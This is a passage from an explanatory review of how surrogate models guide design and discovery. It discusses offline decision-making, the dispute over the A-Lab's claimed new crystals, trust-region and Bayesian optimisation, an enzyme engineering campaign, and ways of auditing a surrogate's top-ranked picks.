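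The maximum may fall on an action that nobody took in that state. If doctors never gave frail patients a very high dose, the records contain no result for it, and its estimated value is pure extrapolation. Among many such actions, some will probably have estimates that are too high, and the rule copies the highest estimate into the values of earlier states. An offline agent can't discover the error by trying the dose, as an agent that could act would.

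Small errors can become large ones in this way. Ma and Zhao restate a standard result that if rewards are wrong by at most ε, the values of the best actions are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the second limit is 100 times the first.

Researchers usually respond by making the agent pessimistic. It can subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimate, or consider only actions similar to those in the records. Suppose every estimate is within u of the true value, where u differs between actions. If the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, its choice can be worse than the best action by up to the sum of the two actions' u values, and the chosen action's u may be enormous. If it instead picks the action with the highest lower limit (estimate − u), the shortfall is at most twice the best action's u. The chosen action is worth at least its own lower limit, which is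 at least as high as the best action's. The best action's lower limit is at most 2u below its true value.

The guarantee is good if the records cover the best action well. Otherwise the agent may give up a large benefit. Suppose a familiar dose has an estimated value of 10 with u = 1, and an untried dose has an estimated value of 17 with u = 12. Their lower limits are 9 and 5, so the pessimistic agent chooses the familiar dose. If the untried dose is really worth 16, patients lose at least 5, and the records will never show the loss. The agent also has to set u correctly for actions outside the data, and the intervals that Lawal and colleagues tested for such actions were often too narrow.

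### Predicted crystals and an autonomous laboratory

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make predicted materials at the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystals, and cross-checked them against a database from Google DeepMind. These databases count a compound as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. The team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

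In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found problems, often more than one, with 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes.

| Problem | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit to the X-ray pattern | 18 |
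| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted order, and a disordered version already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The central issue was whether the atoms were ordered. In the databases, each element has its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random. The ordered structure of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°, but that peak was missing. The atomic spacing was about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made an ordinary mixed crystal of the two oxides, which chemists had studied for years. They worked from digitised graphs instead of the original data, and don't regard their fits as definitive.

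Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team responded in 2026 with *Author Correction*, which explains that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and judged the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets, and counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

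The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds that experimenters had already described disordered versions of 22 of 35 compounds the A-Lab reported making. The two sides still disagree about some identifications. The A-Lab team says it can fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, while Leeman and colleagues can explain many of them with known compounds. Further analysis of the same patterns may not resolve the disagreement, because X-rays can hardly distinguish order from disorder for some pairs of elements, such as tin and antimony.

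### Errors of prediction and errors of identification

The A-Lab, which Ma and Zhao cite as a warning about trusting surrogates, involved two kinds of error. In the first, a compound doesn't form as calculated because the prediction was wrong or the recipe was unsuitable. In the second, software mislabels a known disordered compound as the predicted ordered one, which can hide the failed prediction. A true evaluation therefore checks a surrogate only if someone interprets the result correctly.

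The A-Lab's acknowledged failures were mostly experimental. It didn't obtain 17 of its targets, and Szymanski and colleagues attribute 13 of these failures to problems such as slow reactions and three to errors in the calculations. In one of those three cases, the calculations made a well-known compound, LaMnO₃, look highly unstable, which made a competing target look stable. The calculations had already put the remaining target slightly above the limit for stability.

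In a separate test with stricter rules, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026) melted together the ingredients of 34 compounds that at least one of three databases listed as stable or nearly stable. They compared how well ordered and disordered structures explained each X-ray pattern.

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Ordered structure with the predicted composition | 8 |
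| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered solid | 1 |
| Several other compounds | 11 |
| Not identified | 4 |

Three of the eight ordered compounds were already in the literature, and three of the others were entirely new by the team's strict standard. For three of the ten compounds listed as disordered, the predicted ordered structure would fit the patterns equally well, so the patterns don't establish that those compounds are disordered.

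The predictions often depended on the model. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another. Compounds close to the limit are also subject to the optimizer's curse, because an error that makes a compound look more stable can put it on the list. The eight that formed were mostly further inside the limit than the others. Szymanski and colleagues had found no clear link between calculated stability and success, but they used a different synthesis method and a looser definition of success.

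Searches closer to familiar chemistry can succeed much more often. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that stayed within one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. Another project, on sulphides and selenides in systems with no known compounds of the same type, made none of the 15 it attempted.

Di Gianluca and colleagues also propose a filter. To pass, a compound must have a low predicted chance of disorder, be stable according to calculations in one database, and have a structure that calculations show would not distort by itself. Eleven of their 34 compounds pass, including all eight that formed. But they assessed the filter on the same results they used to devise it, so it will probably do less well on new compounds. They call for tests on many more compounds, especially compositions nobody has examined before.

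## How can an automated design system be checked and corrected?

The A-Lab's databases ranked their crystals before anyone tried to make them. A design system can instead test designs as it goes, and use each result to adjust how much it relies on its surrogate model at the next step. Its operators can also measure how often the designs the surrogate ranks highest perform worse than predicted, and use that rate to decide when they can skip some tests.

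### Trust regions

A trust region contains every design within a certain distance, the radius, of the current one. The system finds the best predicted design inside it, evaluates that design truly and calculates

r = actual improvement / predicted improvement.

Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, adapted this method to the surrogates engineers use. The system moves to the new design only if it is actually better. It widens the radius if r is above about 0.75, which means the surrogate predicted well, and shrinks it if r is below about 0.10.

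In the fertiliser example, where the extra yield is 20x − x², a straight line fitted to doses up to 4 led the farm to a useless dose of 20. Suppose the farm instead redraws the line at each new dose to match the true yield and slope there. The farm starts at 4 units with a radius of 1.5, doubles the radius after a good prediction and halves it after a bad one.

| Current dose | Dose tested | Predicted gain | Actual gain | r | New radius |
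|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 18 | 15.75 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 8.5 | 27 | 18 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 8.5 | 11.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The third test brings no gain, so the farm stays at 8.5 and takes a shorter step to 10 units, the best dose. The farm also has to test a slightly different dose at each stage to find the slope.

Alexandrov and colleagues give two main conditions for the steps to converge. The surrogate must match the true value and slope at each current design, so that its predictions are always good within a small enough radius. For each step, the surrogate must also predict at least a fixed fraction of the improvement that a straight-line model predicts within the radius. The search then approaches a point where the slope is zero, usually a local optimum. If the yield had a second, higher peak at 18 units, the farm could still stop at 10.

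Many surrogates don't give exact slopes. *Derivative-Free Multiobjective Trust Region Descent Method Using Radial Basis Function Surrogate Models* (2021) assumes instead that the surrogate becomes more accurate as the radius shrinks. After a poor prediction, if the surrogate is inaccurate, the method first improves it and leaves the radius unchanged. Convergence can also be slow. *A consistently adaptive trust-region method* (2024) reports that on some functions the usual ratio test needs about four times as many steps to halve the remaining error, and proposes a modified ratio.

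A system detects that its radius is too large when a step fails. Such a failure is acceptable in a simulation or on a small plot of land, but not in flutter testing, where it can destroy the aircraft.

### Validity domains

Projects that can't run a true evaluation at every step can use a validity domain, which keeps the search close to the existing data. The domain doesn't move or change size in response to tests, although some researchers call it a trust region too.

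*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes several ways to keep a design close to the recorded data. The simplest keeps each input within its recorded range, and another keeps the design inside the convex hull of the data. The hull may be too strict when there are many inputs, so some researchers add a margin around it. Others train a model to recognise unusual designs and exclude them.

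For the farm, the hull contains doses from 0 to 4 units. Within that range, the best dose according to the line fitted to the original data, 16x + 2, is 4 units, with a predicted extra yield of 66, close to the true 64. Zhu and Burer propose a stricter test, in which a design and its predicted outcome together must lie in the hull of the recorded designs and outcomes. The only recorded yield at 4 units is 64, so a prediction of 66 fails. The largest dose that passes is 3⅓ units, where the line's prediction of 55.3 is closer to the true yield of 55.6, but that yield is lower than the 64 from 4 units.

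In Zhu and Burer's experiments, the stricter test routinely did better than other validity domains, especially at keeping the predicted value of the chosen design close to its true value. But a farm that only tries doses near those in its data will never find the best dose, which is 10 units.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation deliberately tests some designs about which the surrogate is uncertain. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each untested design a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. One common rule chooses the design with the highest expected improvement,

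EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here b is the best value measured so far, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under that curve to the left of z.

Suppose b is 10. Design A has μ = 10.5 and σ = 1, while design B has μ = 8 and σ = 4. A has a 69% chance of beating the record and B only 31%, but B could beat it by much more. The expected improvement is 0.70 for A and 0.79 for B, so the system tests B.

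Another rule chooses the design with the highest upper limit, such as μ + 2σ. This is the opposite of the pessimistic rule for offline agents. Optimism makes sense here because the system tests the design before anyone relies on it, so an overestimate usually uses up one test and improves the surrogate. *ALF* (2026), a software framework for such searches, separates these rules from active-learning rules, which choose tests to make the surrogate accurate in general.

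The method can fail if σ is too small in an unexplored region, because the system may never look there. It can also start slowly. *A System One Approach to General Protein Evolution* (2026) simulated searches on a protein whose variants had already been measured. The best variant that Bayesian optimisation had found was on average 0.76 times as fit as the natural protein after 16 tests, and 5.00 times as fit after 64. Pev, the paper's own general-purpose model, reached 1.43 after 16 tests and 5.33 after 64.

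### An enzyme campaign

*ProTEUS* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) alternated predictions with laboratory tests to improve levansucrase, a bacterial enzyme that turns sugar into a food thickener. In each round, the system proposed 30 variants, the laboratory measured all of them, and the results updated the model. The limit on mutations rose by at most one per round, which kept new variants close to tested ones.

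| Mutations per variant | Best activity (natural enzyme = 1) | Rank correlation of score with activity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 8.94 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 14.03 | 0.38 |

In the first round, variants with higher scores tended to be slightly less active, but one variant in the batch was 4.5 times as active as the natural enzyme. The team found it because they measured the whole batch. The correlations between score and activity may understate the model's ability, since they cover only variants the model had already selected from a much larger set.

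A second campaign, on an enzyme that breaks down aldehydes, reached a 6.85-fold improvement after 150 variants, so the abstract's claim of more than tenfold gains holds for only one of the two enzymes. The team purified the best variant from this campaign and confirmed that it was more active than an equal amount of the natural enzyme. Repeat tests are useful because the optimizer's curse also applies to noisy measurements. Zhang and colleagues compared their system with rival methods only in simulations, so the laboratory results don't show how much of the gain came from the model.

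### The separation principle

Ma and Zhao propose a "separation principle" for all such systems. A system may use predictions to choose what to test next and to train other models, but it may use only true evaluations to certify a result. Certifying includes ruling out a candidate, ending the search and reporting a value.

Suppose the system keeps an interval for each candidate, calculated only from true evaluations, and that with 95% probability all the intervals contain the true values throughout the search. The system certifies a candidate as best only if its lower limit is above every other candidate's upper limit. The certificate is then correct with at least 95% probability however bad the surrogate is, although a bad surrogate can waste tests.

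Ma and Zhao also constructed a case in which a system breaks the rule and confirms a wrong answer. Candidate A is worth 0 and candidate B is worth 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. In each round, the system records each prediction as if it were a measurement. The averages stay at 1 and 0, while the intervals shrink as the records accumulate. If each interval extends 1/√k on either side of the average after k rounds, then after five rounds A's interval runs from 0.55 to 1.45 and B's from −0.45 to 0.45. The intervals no longer overlap, so the system certifies A without having tested either candidate.

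Adding some true evaluations wouldn't necessarily prevent this. With one true evaluation for every two predictions, the averages would settle at 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B, and the system would still certify A. It makes this error because it treats copies of the same prediction as independent evidence. This example doesn't rule out using predictions in certification if the system first calibrates them against true evaluations.

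Ma and Zhao compared several ways of searching for good settings for a learning method. The search reached a target quality after 94 true evaluations when a surrogate model proposed the settings, and after 204 when they were proposed at random. A surrogate trained only on poor settings made the search slower than random for most of the run, but the system still reported only tested results. When the system accepted that surrogate's choice without testing it, it reported a score of 0.43, but the actual score was 0.34.

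Full certification can take an extremely large number of evaluations. Certifying a choice among 1,152 settings to within 5% of the range of scores took an average of about 480,000 noisy evaluations, while the searches that only recommended a setting used 340.

### Why random spot checks miss the winner's errors

A surrogate's error rate on random candidates may not apply to the candidate it ranks highest, because that candidate isn't chosen at random. This limits how much work an engineer can save by testing some random candidates once, counting how many the surrogate badly overestimates, and then relying on it for many choices.

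Suppose the surrogate badly overestimates 0.1% of candidates and the system screens 100 at a time. The chance that a pool contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If a design system badly overestimates 1 in 1,000 candidates and always ranks those above the others, the winner from a pool of 100 candidates is a bad overestimate 9.5% of the time. With pools of 1,000 candidates, this rises to 63%. An engineer who tested 300 random candidates would have a 74% chance of finding no bad overestimates.

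Ma and Zhao show that random checks can also be too strict. One of their surrogates badly overestimated 4.8% of random candidates but none of its winners, because the candidates it badly overestimated ranked far from the top.

### Auditing the winners

Ma and Zhao recommend an audit that imitates how the system will use the surrogate. In each round, the auditor draws a new pool of 100 candidates, uses the surrogate to pick the winner and evaluates only that winner. If the surrogate badly overestimates a share q of its winners, the chance of T rounds without a bad overestimate is (1 − q)ᵀ. For q = 1% and T = 300, this is about 5%. After 300 rounds without a bad overestimate, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

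Audits can also set a floor that most future winners should meet. After 120 audits, the auditor takes the 12th-lowest true value as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. If the measurements are noisy, the auditor has to lower the floor somewhat.

The table shows how many true evaluations each claim requires, at 95% confidence and for pools of 100. All the figures except the floor assume that the audit finds no failures.

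| Claim | Check | True evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of winners are badly overestimated | random candidates | about 30,000 |
| At most 1% of winners are badly overestimated | winners | about 300 |
| At most 20% of winners are below a stated floor | winners | 120 |
| At most 10% of winners are clearly worse than the best in their pool | winners against new candidates | about 6,000 |

Checking the last claim takes many evaluations because testing the winner can't reveal that the surrogate overlooked a better candidate. The auditor has to compare each winner with a new random candidate, and good candidates that the surrogate underrates may be very rare. Ma and Zhao proved that, in the worst case, no other kind of audit needs far fewer evaluations.

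They also compared the audit with a one-sided version of conformal prediction, using 120 true evaluations for each. The conformal floors were meant to fail 20% of the time, and did roughly that for random candidates, but for winners they failed 99% of the time in the worst of 16 cases. The audit's floors failed at most 15% of the time.

If a surrogate fails its audit, the best repair is to correct its highest predictions first. In simulations, replacing 50 to 530 of these with true values was enough for the surrogate to pass. When the predictions to correct were chosen at random, the surrogate still failed in every case after 6,400 corrections.

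### When approval lapses

An audit applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. Retraining can change which candidates rank highest, even with the same method and amount of data. The surrogate's own predictions are not grounds for renewing the approval, because that would be another case of self-confirmation.

A shift in the candidates can also invalidate an audit. Let β be the largest difference between the old and new sources in the probability of any set of candidates. The guaranteed limit on the failure rate rises by up to β times the pool size. With pools of 100, a β of 0.01 can raise the limit by 1, so the guarantee no longer rules out any failure rate.

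Actual losses can be much smaller. When Ma and Zhao added more weak designs to the pools, the failure rate first exceeded the 20% limit at a β of about 0.2, reaching 22% for the worst surrogate. A new audit of 120 evaluations restored a valid floor in all 48 cases. These tests changed only the proportions of familiar designs, and a system that starts proposing unfamiliar ones could lose accuracy much faster.

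### How much an audit saves

Ma and Zhao measured how much an audited surrogate reduces the number of true evaluations needed to find a design in the top 1%, using the task with 15,625 neural-network architectures. Random designs take an average of 100 true evaluations per success. When the surrogate picked the design from each pool of 100, about a quarter of its picks were in the top 1%, so each success took about four true evaluations, a 25-fold reduction.

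It leaves out 200 evaluations for training the surrogate and 120 for the audit. In a campaign that finds 100 good designs, these add 3.2 evaluations per design, which brings the total to about 7.2 and the saving to 14-fold. The saving is sixfold for 25 designs, and there is none for fewer than four. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that they compare against random search, and that a method such as Bayesian optimisation could close part of the gap.

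The levansucrase campaign tested only 90 variants and updated its model after every round. An audit of 120 winners would have required more tests than the whole campaign, and the approval would have lapsed at the next update. For such a project, testing every proposed design is better. An audit is worthwhile when a fixed surrogate will be used to choose many designs.

Data from a search for the best design may also prepare a surrogate poorly for an audit. In one simulation, a surrogate trained on random designs needed 600 training evaluations before it could be approved for choosing nearly the best candidate using as few resources as possible. A surrogate that always selected the designs it predicted would be best needed 1,800, because it had learned too little about the regions it should have ranked lower.

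### Where audits don't help

An audit can't reduce the number of true evaluations needed to certify the best item on a fixed list if testing one item gives no information about the others. Any untested item could be the best, so each needs at least one true evaluation. If similar items have similar values, testing one also gives information about its neighbours, so fewer evaluations may be enough.

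Many true evaluations are too slow or dangerous to repeat 120 times. A steelmaker can't wait for 120 successive four-year creep tests, although it could run some in parallel. Auditing proposed drug doses would mean giving patients the doses that the surrogate is most likely to overrate.

Even the true evaluation may be a poor proxy for what people want. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to design aptamers, short DNA strands that bind to a chosen protein. The laboratory attached the protein to magnetic beads and counted which strands stuck. In the second round for the protein myoglobin, a set of strands was tested against several proteins. Of the 89 that bound myoglobin, 72 also stuck to other proteins. Nearly all of these 72 formed a four-stranded shape that sticks to many surfaces.

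The team found the problem by also testing the strands on bare beads and on other proteins. The agents then switched to other shapes, and the share of new designs that bound to myoglobin rose from 3.7% to 33.5%. By contrast, a classifier trained on early results without the bare-bead correction had learned to favour the sticky strands.

The separation principle wouldn't have prevented this, because every sticky strand had passed a real measurement. Cutts and colleagues later tested eight strands individually against another protein, thrombin, and the results agreed well with the pooled measurements (correlation 0.90). They didn't repeat this check for myoglobin.
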